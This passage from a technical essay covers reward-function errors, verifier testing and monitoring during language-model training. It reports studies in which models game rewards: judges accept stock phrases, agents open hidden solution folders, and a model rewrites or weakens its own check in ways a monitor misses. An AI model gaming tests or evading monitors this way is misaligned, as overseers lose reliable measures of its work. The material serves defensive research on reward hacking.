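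Half of those 398 findings seem to be *axioms* in a single benchmark, where the programs found 199. An axiom is a fact that a file asserts without proof, so a model can "prove" it by citing it. Another 79 findings are counterexamples, which show that the formal statement is false.

The audit also describes errors that people found by reading the statements:

| Kind of error | Example | Consequence |
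|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A problem about the midpoints between 997 points doesn't require the points to be different | The statement is false, because 997 identical points have one midpoint and not the required 1,991 |
| Condition too broad | A problem asks for a certain subgroup for some prime number p, but the formal version allows any p | The case p = 1 makes it trivial |
| Missing part | An Olympiad problem asks for a proof and for the cases of equality, but the formal version asks only for the proof | The problem is easier |
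| Contradictory assumptions | A repeating word has a shortest period N, so no smaller number may be a period, but the formal version includes 0 | Every word "repeats" after 0 letters, so the assumptions contradict each other and anything follows |
| Wrong kind of number | The smallest n with 1/2 < n/9 should be 5, but Lean divides whole numbers and drops the remainder | 1/2 becomes 0 and the smallest n becomes 9 |
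| Error in the source | The English problem swaps two variables in the solution of an equation | A faithful translation is also wrong |

Benchmark maintainers have since corrected some of these statements. Harmonic also repaired statements in one of the benchmarks, miniF2F, that had become trivial or impossible in Lean.

Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic. Lean gives every expression a value, even those that mathematicians leave undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. One problem is to find the day t on which a price of t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But the formal version uses natural numbers, so 4 − 24 becomes 0 and the price is 180.

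Requiring an outcome for every case looked like a pure advantage in reward machines, but it also means the language has no undefined cases to warn about. If somebody forgets to exclude division by zero, Lean uses 0 as the result and continues, much as a reward machine would if a programmer had typed "Stay, 0" into an inconvenient cell. The audit's programs flagged 1,518 divisions and 796 subtractions that might have this kind of problem.

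Misstated problems can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible as stated. Two proof-writing models had solved none of them before, but afterwards one solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, the models they tested scored lower after people repaired statements that were too easy. The two effects can partly cancel, so a benchmark's overall score may look reasonable even when many of its problems are wrong.

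They also found a bug in the part of the process that Lean is supposed to guarantee. Before version 4.20.0, one proof command could report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. At least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this. It was an implementation bug, and Lean's developers fixed it without having to consider the purpose of any theorem.

### Whether people can check a formal specification

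If no program can compare a specification with the intent, a person has to do it. Experiments give little evidence that people can read temporal logic, although researchers often recommend it on those grounds.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied linear temporal logic, the language of the coffee formula `F delivered & G !spilled`. They became interested after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake while introducing the logic and nobody in the audience, some of whom knew it, noticed. They first collected questions that tended to confuse students. They then gave a selection to students in a logic course and to researchers who already knew the logic:

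| Participants | Wrong when turning English into a formula | Wrong when turning a formula into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

These rates overstate everyday error because the researchers picked questions that confuse people. But the participants did worse at writing formulas than at reading them, and a designer has to write them. The most common writing mistake was leaving out an "always". In the coffee formula, this would give `F delivered & !spilled`, which forbids a spill only at the first step, so the robot could spill coffee at every later step and still satisfy the specification.

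Two experiments at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory came closer to the task of judging a reward. Both used signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification of the plans that one team could follow. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan could meet the specification. Each person judged 30 cases.

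On average, participants got 45% right, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three answers. They tended to approve specifications, and when a specification allowed a losing plan, more answers were wrong than right. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that called temporal logic specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested that claim on anyone except its authors.

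Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve on this by having people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications, with two possible answers for each. One group just answered. A second group first drew example routes that supported their answer, and a third did the same while software checked that each route met the specification. The groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent.

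A guess would be right half the time, so 65% is a poor result for a safety check. Even a majority vote of three such people would be right only about 72% of the time if their mistakes were independent. The participants also had a simple intent to check against and knew exactly what it was, which designers rarely do. The agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going next to an opponent. However, many of the participants were beginners, and they had one short session to learn the logic. Neither experiment tested reward machines, and a small table may well be easier to read than a formula with up to 97 symbols.

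Siu and colleagues suspect that people stop looking once they find one plan that works, which would explain the approvals. One participant in Hurley and colleagues' study instead imagined a robot that was trying to get caught and asked whether the specification would stop it. This is a good way to read a reward, because training also searches for whatever the reward's text permits.

Tools can help people find such cases. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates a safety standard for automated driving into formulas, describes a program that shows examples of what a formula means. The user compares these with the intended meaning and revises the formula. The researchers found the program useful despite their backgrounds in logic, but they report no experiment measuring how many errors it catches.

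Language models can also do some of the reading. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, to compare formal statements of 92 problems with the English versions. It caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models may well be more accurate, but if the English omits what the designer wanted, even a perfect comparison of the two texts would not reveal the omission.

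### Restrictions that exclude some specification errors

The boat's endless circling is a specification error, but a suitable restriction could have prevented or exposed it. The three restrictions below show how much a restricted language can do and what the designer must supply.

#### Extra reward that cancels around a loop

Suppose a language doesn't let designers write extra rewards for progress directly. They can only give each state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, and the language computes the extra reward for moving from s to s′:

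γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. To see what it does, add up the discounted extra reward over three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the run goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the language sets the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the policy did, so the extra reward can't change which policy is best.

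For the boat, let Φ measure progress along the track. It starts at 0 and rises by 10 for every 3 seconds of normal driving, so it approaches 300 just before the finishing line. Suppose that the lagoon lies where Φ is 100, and that a lap takes the boat forward to 110 and back again. Without discounting, the lap earns 10 points and then loses them. With the earlier discount factor of 0.99 per second, a five-second lap changes the total by

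100 × 0.99⁵ − 100 ≈ −4.9

The original targets gave 30 points per lap. If the designer replaces them with this shaping and adds a bonus B for finishing, circling forever is worth 0 and finishing at once is worth 0.405B. Any positive bonus then makes finishing better, whereas with the original targets the bonus had to exceed 1,017.

The designer has to supply a sensible Φ. A poor one won't change which policy is best, but it can slow training. The language has to use the same discount factor as the training algorithm. If it left out the discount, the boat would earn a little reward for every second it spent where Φ is high.

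The end of the race also needs care. Suppose there is no discounting and a race lasts at most 600 seconds. Unless the potential drops to zero at the time limit as well as at the finish line, a boat that waits just short of the line until time runs out keeps nearly 300 points. A boat that crosses the line loses those points and is left with the bonus B, so if B is 200, waiting scores higher.

The restriction prevents faulty shaping, but the language still has to allow some base reward, and a designer can put the original mistake there. If the designer keeps the 10 points per target and only adds the shaping, every run's total changes by the same amount, so the bonus for finishing has to be as large as before.

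#### Reward only for a completed condition

A language could instead give 1 point once, when a condition first becomes true, and allow no other reward. A designer then can't write "10 points per target", because the language has no way to add up points. If the condition is "the boat has crossed the finishing line", a boat that circles forever earns nothing.

The designer has to state the right condition and provide a reliable signal for it. The agent also has to reach the condition often enough during training to learn from it, which is why the reward in NetHack was based on the score instead of a win.

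The language excludes the accumulation of points, but a designer can reintroduce it by writing the wrong condition, which can bring the loop back. The course has 30 targets, so a designer might write "the boat has hit 30 targets" and assume that only a boat near the finishing line could have done so. But the boat hits three reappearing targets on each five-second lap of the lagoon, so it can reach 30 in 50 seconds, while the course takes 90. With discounting, the point is worth about 0.61 in the lagoon and 0.40 on the course, so looping earns more than finishing the course.

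#### Checking the reward against a stated property

The remaining approach leaves the reward unchanged and adds a statement about it, such as "a run that never finishes cannot outscore one that does". A *model checker*, a program that searches all the states of a finite model, can test this statement. For the original reward, it would return a counterexample in which the agent drives to the lagoon and hits the same three targets forever. The designer would see the exploit before training.

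The check can find the loop only if someone has built a model of the track that includes the lagoon and the reappearing targets. If the model removes each target after one hit, it contains no loop and the check passes.

Somebody also has to state the property, and even this short sentence can be read in two ways. The first is that every run that finishes beats every run that doesn't. With discounting, almost no reward satisfies this, because a boat that finishes after an hour earns practically nothing, even with a bonus of 2,000, while a boat that hits one target and stops earns 10. The second, more useful reading is that the best run that finishes beats the best run that doesn't. With the discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 2,000 satisfies this reading.

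That reading can be too weak. In the version with a 600-second limit and no discounting, any bonus above 240 points passes the check, but the highest-scoring run still circles until the last moment and only then finishes. To catch this, the designer would have to think of another property, such as "finishing sooner never earns less".

### When the language is too weak

Restricting a language can also cause specification errors. If designers can't write what they want, they write the nearest thing the language allows.

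A designer who wants a robot to collect as much litter as possible in a park could write a Python program that gives one point per item. That program might contain a bug, such as counting an item again after the robot drops it. In the language that rewards only completed conditions, the designer has to choose a threshold. If the condition is "at least 20 items", a robot that could collect 60 gets no more reward after 20. If it is "at least 60 items", the robot gets no reward on a day when the park contains only 50, even if it collects them all. Neither version can reward the same item twice, so the language prevents that bug, but both versions misstate the designer's goal even if all the code is correct.

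Adamczewski and Bloom describe two benchmarks of open mathematical problems that accept only answers a program can check directly, such as a graph or a formula. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so these benchmarks can't include them. One of them, HorizonMath, asks for exact formulas and accepts an answer if its value matches a reference number to high precision. Matching the number is only a proxy for finding the right formula, and a model could pass by writing the number itself into its answer. HorizonMath therefore needs a language model to reject such answers, which brings back the kind of verifier that is easiest to fool.

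Adamczewski and Bloom avoid this proxy by requiring a proof in Lean, a much more expressive language. Their format is also limited, because a model can only prove or disprove a given statement. For example, one famous problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so they turned the problem into three statements, one for each number. This workaround loses almost nothing here because there are so few possible answers.

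A designer may also settle for an unnecessary proxy by wrongly concluding that the language cannot express the original requirement. Greenman and colleagues let participants answer that temporal logic could not express a given English sentence. Participants gave this answer seven times in the first two rounds, and were wrong every time. So a team that adopts a restricted language should ask someone who knows it well before replacing the original wording with a proxy.

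A restricted language is therefore a better choice when it can easily express the intent, as a reward machine can for the coffee delivery. Specifying "write an accurate summary" in such a language would replace the goal with whatever the available signals can measure.

### How often the specification is at fault

How much a team gains by removing implementation bugs depends on how many of its failures they cause. Figures from industrial control systems give a rough idea. In *Out of Control*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive classified 34 incidents by the stage of work that was mainly to blame:

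| Stage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered service | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

Even if a better programming language had prevented every design and implementation fault, 29 of the 34 incidents would still have happened. Hurley and colleagues quote a stronger claim by Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors".

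With only 34 incidents, the true share caused by specification errors could plausibly lie between about 29% and 61%, even if the incidents had been selected at random. They weren't, and they come from factories and plants, whose controllers don't search for loopholes. Training exploits faults in the code as readily as faults in the specification, so the proportions for reward functions could be quite different.

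## Testing a reward before and during training

A team seldom knows in advance which kind of fault its reward contains, so it has to test for all of them. Six checks fit before training, in this order:

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the specification before the code | Undecided cases and ambiguous wording | Bugs in code that doesn't exist yet, and wishes that nobody wrote down |
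| 2. Score hand-made runs whose order of merit is known | Bugs and specification errors that affect those runs | Exploits that nobody imagined |
| 3. Run trivial policies | Reward for doing nothing, and unhandled cases | Exploits that take skill |
| 4. Write a second, stricter verifier independently | Bugs in only one of the two | Errors that both share |
| 5. Search for outputs on which the two disagree | Bugs that nobody imagined | Shared errors, and outputs that the search never produces |
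| 6. Have people inspect the highest-scoring runs | Bugs, specification errors and environment faults | Good runs that scored badly, and exploits too subtle for the readers |

The team writes the specification before the reward code, because someone who writes it afterwards tends to describe what the code already does. To test the specification, the team can describe a few runs to two colleagues and ask each to score them using only the specification. It needs more work wherever they disagree or can't give a score. Cursor might have avoided its first exploit by asking what an invalid tool call should score.

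### Runs with a known order of merit

In the second check, the designers rank some runs by judgement and the code scores them. Take the boat race without discounting, with a 600-second limit and a finishing bonus of 200 points:

| Run, from best to worst | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finishes and hits all 30 targets | 500 |
| Finishes and hits 15 targets | 350 |
| Stops halfway after hitting 15 targets | 150 |
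| Circles the lagoon until time runs out | 3,600 |

Four runs make six pairs, and the reward scores the worse run higher in three of them. The selection error is therefore 0.5, the same as choosing at random, even though the code implements its specification correctly. Without the last run, the error would be zero, so this check can reveal circling only if somebody thinks to include a run that does it.

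Arunkumar and colleagues built such a test for their access-rule verifiers. For each of 60 situations, they wrote explanations of known quality, including faithful ones, partial ones and ones padded with irrelevant features. In their first set of training runs, the loss of true reward was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of training steps that gave the model any signal. The constant of proportionality was 1.81 for verifiers that scored explanations too generously on average and 0.77 for those that scored them too harshly. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal in 60% of steps, the loss would be about 0.22 for the generous verifiers and 0.09 for the harsh ones.

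They fitted these constants after the runs, and the constants fell to 0.565 and 0.175 on a second implementation. The test therefore can't predict how large the damage will be. But generous verifiers did more harm per unit of selection error in both implementations, so a team that must choose between a verifier that is too generous and one that is too harsh should probably choose the harsh one.

Altering correct outputs is an easy way to produce more test cases. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes changing reference runs in ways known to keep them correct or make them wrong, then checking that the verifier accepts or rejects each one accordingly. Rajan tested the graders of 40 scientific tasks on 780 corrupted copies of the reference outputs, with rescaled numbers, shuffled rows or missing values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of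 rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward to a table that was missing the location of every optimum.

A language model told to attack the same tasks had hacked none of these five. Attackers look for ways to avoid doing the task, but the flaw in these graders was that they checked answers too loosely. One grader accepted a map whose values were 34% too large. The specification was incomplete because it didn't settle how much error was acceptable, and Rajan left the grader unrepaired because that is a question for experts in the field.

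### Trivial policies

Policies that do nothing, act at random or return empty output take almost no compute to run. If any of them earns more than a negligible reward, someone should find out why. Testing with empty output would have exposed both the proof checker that accepted a proof with no steps and the test report that showed no failures because no tests had run.

A policy that always gives the same answer is also worth trying. One that always chose A would have scored 100% on the mathematics problems whose correct option was always A, revealing a fault in the training data that tests of the reward code alone would have missed.

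Trivial outputs matter most when the verifier is a language model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a judge that accepted stock phrases, a flaw discovered only after a training run had collapsed. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes scoring such strings before training, with the same prompt and settings the judge would have during training. One judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of problems. Another, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of 471 problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings.

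How much a low acceptance rate matters depends on how often the policy produces the string:

rewarded exploits per step = responses per step × share containing the string × acceptance rate

The study's figures imply about 256 responses per step. If 4.4% of them were "Thought process:" and the second judge rewarded 1.5% of those, it would reward about 0.17 per step, or 50 over 300 steps. The researchers didn't train against this judge because a deliberately weakened one had been exploited with about 300 rewarded responses. Fifty hasn't been shown to be safe, and the string's share of responses could grow once training starts to reward it.

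### Searching for disagreements

The fourth and fifth checks form one procedure. Someone who hasn't seen the first verifier writes a stricter one from the same specification, then a program generates many outputs and keeps those on which the two disagree. Ray's fuzzing study, a small worked example, pairs a deliberately buggy verifier with a strict one for each of three tasks: arithmetic, tool calls in JSON (a text format made of named fields), and short Python functions.

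| Task | Planted bugs | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Takes the first number anywhere, needs no marked final answer, ignores contradictory answers, allows too large an error | 0.832 |
| Tool calls | Checks only that required fields exist, ignores extra or duplicate fields, picks a call out of surrounding text | 0.869 |
| Code | Runs only the visible tests, accepts printed text as a result, sets no time limit | 0.557 |

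These are averages over ten repetitions, each with 120 wrong arithmetic answers, 500 wrong tool calls and 100 wrong programs. The strict verifiers accepted none of the wrong outputs.

Ray then added the missing checks one at a time. For arithmetic, the buggy verifier accepted 100 of the 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, a check for contradictions left it at 28, and a tight numerical tolerance reduced it to 0. For tool calls, the number of wrong answers accepted fell from 437 of 500 to 374 once the verifier checked the tool's name, and to 187 once it also checked the values in the fields. Rejecting extra fields then reduced it to 124, rejecting duplicate fields to 62, and rejecting surrounding text to 0. For code, ignoring printed text reduced the number from 55 of 100 to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to 0.

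A team can use the sequence to decide which repairs to make first, but how much each check contributes depends on its place in the order. The contradiction check removed nothing after the marker requirement, though it might have removed a good deal if it had come earlier.

Ray also measured how quickly a search finds an exploit if it sees only the reward. The search succeeded within two queries in 94 of 100 trials on arithmetic and 98 of 100 on tool calls, and it always succeeded within four. It need not be skilful to do this. If each query succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of two queries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)², so the two-query results correspond to p ≈ 0.76 on arithmetic and p ≈ 0.86 on tool calls. In that case, most of the responses in the search's fixed pool must already have been exploits.

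The study is limited to toy tasks with bugs that Ray planted, and the generated outputs target those same bugs. The search experiments treat the strict verifier's judgments as ground truth, but the verifier was shown to be error-free only on the generated cases. None of the experiments trained a language model.

Sampling outputs from the model about to be trained gives a more realistic search. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled 16 programs per task from a small coding model and counted those that passed the task's usual three or so tests but failed a larger set of about a hundred. Tasks with more such programs tended to be the ones where training later rewarded more wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

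One search is not enough, however. Rajan's stronger attacker found 28 or 29 vulnerable tasks out of 49 in each of three runs with the same instructions, but 35 different ones across the three runs combined.

### The cost of strictness

A verifier that rejects everything has no false positives, so a team also has to measure what a stricter verifier does to correct answers. Ray ran existing checkers on 100 arithmetic answers, of which 40 were correct:

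| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share of all answers accepted | Share it could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0.500 | 0.90 |
| Stricter checker built on SymPy | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0.400 | 0.76 |

In this sample, the ten answers that the stricter checker stopped accepting were exactly the ten false positives. It lost no correct answers, although Ray presents the fall in acceptance as a drawback of strictness. The 24 answers it could not read, shown in the last column, are more worrying, because some of those would be correct in a more varied sample. By Youden's index, the stricter checker would lose its advantage if it rejected more than a sixth of correct answers.

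A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it could not read any of them. The sample contained no correct tool calls, so the false-positive rate of zero would have hidden this failure if it were the only measure.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a language model repair the verifiers of 102 command-line tasks after showing it successful attacks. Claude Opus 5 solved the tasks honestly in 93.1% of attempts with the original verifiers, but in only 83.0% after unchecked repairs. The rate was 93.8% when the team accepted a repair only after reviewing it, replaying known honest solutions and having a fresh solver complete the task.

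Those safeguards also excluded some strictness that would have stopped attacks. Attackers who could read the verifier succeeded in 83.3% of attempts against the checked repairs and 72.5% against the unchecked ones. Repeating the cycle of attack and checked repair lowered the attackers' success rate to 63.1%, with an honest success rate of 91.2%. Many tasks remained open to attack, as they did after BenchJack's repeated patching.

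### Errors that both verifiers share

Let R_A and R_B be the rewards that two verifiers give the same run. Then

R_A − R_B = (R_A − R_spec) − (R_B − R_spec)

The right side contains only the two implementation bugs. R_intent doesn't appear, so searching for disagreements can't reveal a specification error that both verifiers follow. For example, two bug-free programs for the boat race would both give 10 points for every target in the lagoon. A bug that both programmers made would also cancel, so the second verifier has to be independent.

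Adding verifiers helps less if they make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, acting as judges, were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Under the usual formula for equally correlated votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), this corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.44. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that if the judges share a doubt about some kind of correct answer, the trained model learns to refuse questions that call for such answers, and using a jury of judges doesn't prevent this.

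Finding a shared specification error therefore requires judgements from people who did not help write the specification, such as future users or experts in the task. They should see runs without scores and say which they prefer and why. If they read the specification first, they may apply it and repeat its mistake. They can also carry out the sixth check.

Reading the highest-scoring runs is a much more efficient way to find exploits than reading runs at random. Suppose that 9% of all runs succeed legitimately, 1% succeed through an exploit and the rest receive no reward. A random sample of thirty runs would include at least one exploit with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%. Among the rewarded runs, one in ten is an exploit, so the probability for a sample of thirty rises to 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%. Reading a few rejected runs as well can reveal false negatives, which are correct solutions that the reward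 wrongly scored as failures.

Someone should also read the cases where the two verifiers disagree, because the stricter one isn't always right. In one family of training runs, a larger test set rejected 2,821 programs that had been rewarded. Zhang audited all of them and could confirm only about 48% as wrong.

### Monitoring during training

A verifier that passed every check can become less reliable as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's. They recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting an independent reward alongside the training reward.

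The independent measure must not influence the policy, or it becomes another training reward. The clearest warning is a training reward that rises while the independent measure falls, as happened when Arunkumar and colleagues' model learned to pad its explanations. The size of the gap between the two is less informative. In another run by Arunkumar and colleagues, a verifier with a missing rule gave a final reward of 0.619 when the true reward was 0.875, yet the model had improved about as much as those trained on the exact reward. In Zhang's experiment, weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the model did only 0.20 points worse on new tasks than one trained with the larger test set.

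It also helps to track simple facts about the outputs. As training went on, the padded explanations cited more features (from 6.0 to 7.5 on average in one run), while their length fell from 65 words to 57. A team tracking only length would have missed the problem. In an early training run with Gaia2's verifier, the warning sign was increasingly complex code in the agent's actions, which overwhelmed the language model judging them. A general style check stopped this.

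A policy can also exploit an independent measure, especially one that resembles the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against judges that reason before they answer. The policies' outputs also earned undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge that was supposed to provide the true score. Human judgements or the results of running code are safer independent measures than a second judge of the same type.

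### Environments with planted flaws

A team can also plant a flaw and log every use of it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added such flaws to text games. In some games they hid a file with the solution, which imitates an environment fault. In others they put a bug in the game and let the model find the source code, which imitates an implementation bug. Twelve models used the hidden solution in 12.7% of trials on average and the bug in 34.8%. GPT-5.4 never read the solution but exploited the bug in 28% of trials, so a model that ignores one flaw may still exploit another.

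Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, which Efroni and colleagues released in August 2026, applies the method to 89 command-line tasks. Each task contains a folder with the reference solution and the tests, and a program records every time an agent opens those files. The researchers ran five models with increasingly specific instructions:

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
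|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The middle column is closest to practice, because designers can't name a flaw they don't know about. The first column is harder to interpret because a note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 openly reported having used them.

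These rates are lower bounds because the log covers only the planted flaws. They also measure how readily a model uses a flaw and provide no information about flaws in the team's own reward.

Both studies tested finished models. A team could run the same tasks on saved versions of a model during training, and a rising rate of exploitation would be a reason to inspect the reward. The team should keep those runs out of the training data, since rewarding them would teach the model the exploit.

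### Confining what a model learns from exploits

Penalizing the exploits that a monitor flags makes the ones it misses more attractive by comparison. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 on average and two exploits each earn 1, but the monitor detects only one of them. A penalty of 1 reduces that exploit's reward to 0, and the undetected exploit becomes the best option.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, propose a method called GRAFT that leaves the reward alone and controls where in the network the learning happens:

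1. Add two equally large sets of new parameters to the model, one to keep and one to discard, and freeze the original parameters.
2. Let the model attempt tasks with both sets switched on.
3. If the monitor doesn't flag an attempt, update both sets.
4. If it does, update only the set to discard, at double strength.
5. Alongside this, train the set to keep by itself, preferably on tasks that offer no exploit.
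6. After training, remove the set to discard.

The doubling in step 4 makes up for the update that the other set doesn't receive. Without it, flagged exploits would be reinforced less than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

They tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment in which a model can alter its own check. Their monitor detected only one exploit, replacing the check with one that always passes. Under a penalty, the model stopped using that exploit but removed a rule from the check in about 26% of attempts, which the monitor could not detect. With GRAFT, the model used exploits in up to 38% of attempts during training. After they removed the second set of parameters, the rate was 1.6%, below its starting rate of 4.7%. In a version without loopholes, the model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than at the start.

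GRAFT can work on either kind of fault because its monitor checks the model's behaviour, regardless of whether the code or the specification caused that behaviour to be rewarded. The altered checks in Countdown-Code exploited an implementation bug. In one of the team's smaller tests, a model earned 1 point for naming the colour of a banana and 0.1 for each use of words such as "actually" or "indeed". The code implemented this rule correctly, so the fault was a specification error. The monitor missed "indeed", and under a penalty the model learned to use that word consistently. Across six such tests, GRAFT left fewer exploits than any other method the team tried.

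Ward and colleagues also tried a version without reinforcement learning, in which Qwen3-32B was trained to imitate coding runs. Half of these runs contained exploits, but the monitor had labelled only a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never cheated, while the untrained model cheated about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most methods led to little cheating, and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

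These results come from small models and settings that the researchers chose because penalties fail in them. The monitors in the reinforcement learning tests were simple rules with known blind spots, and the 32-billion-parameter result comes from one training run per method. When only half of the Countdown-Code prompts allowed exploits, the simpler method of using a special prompt during training and removing it afterwards worked equally well.

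GRAFT can fail if every attempt becomes an exploit, because the model then has no legitimate attempts to learn from. Some useful skill may be lost with the parameters the team removes. An exploit that has little in common with the flagged ones may also remain in the parameters the team keeps. GRAFT doesn't fix the fault in the reward, so any other model trained on that reward can learn the same exploit until someone diagnoses and repairs the fault.
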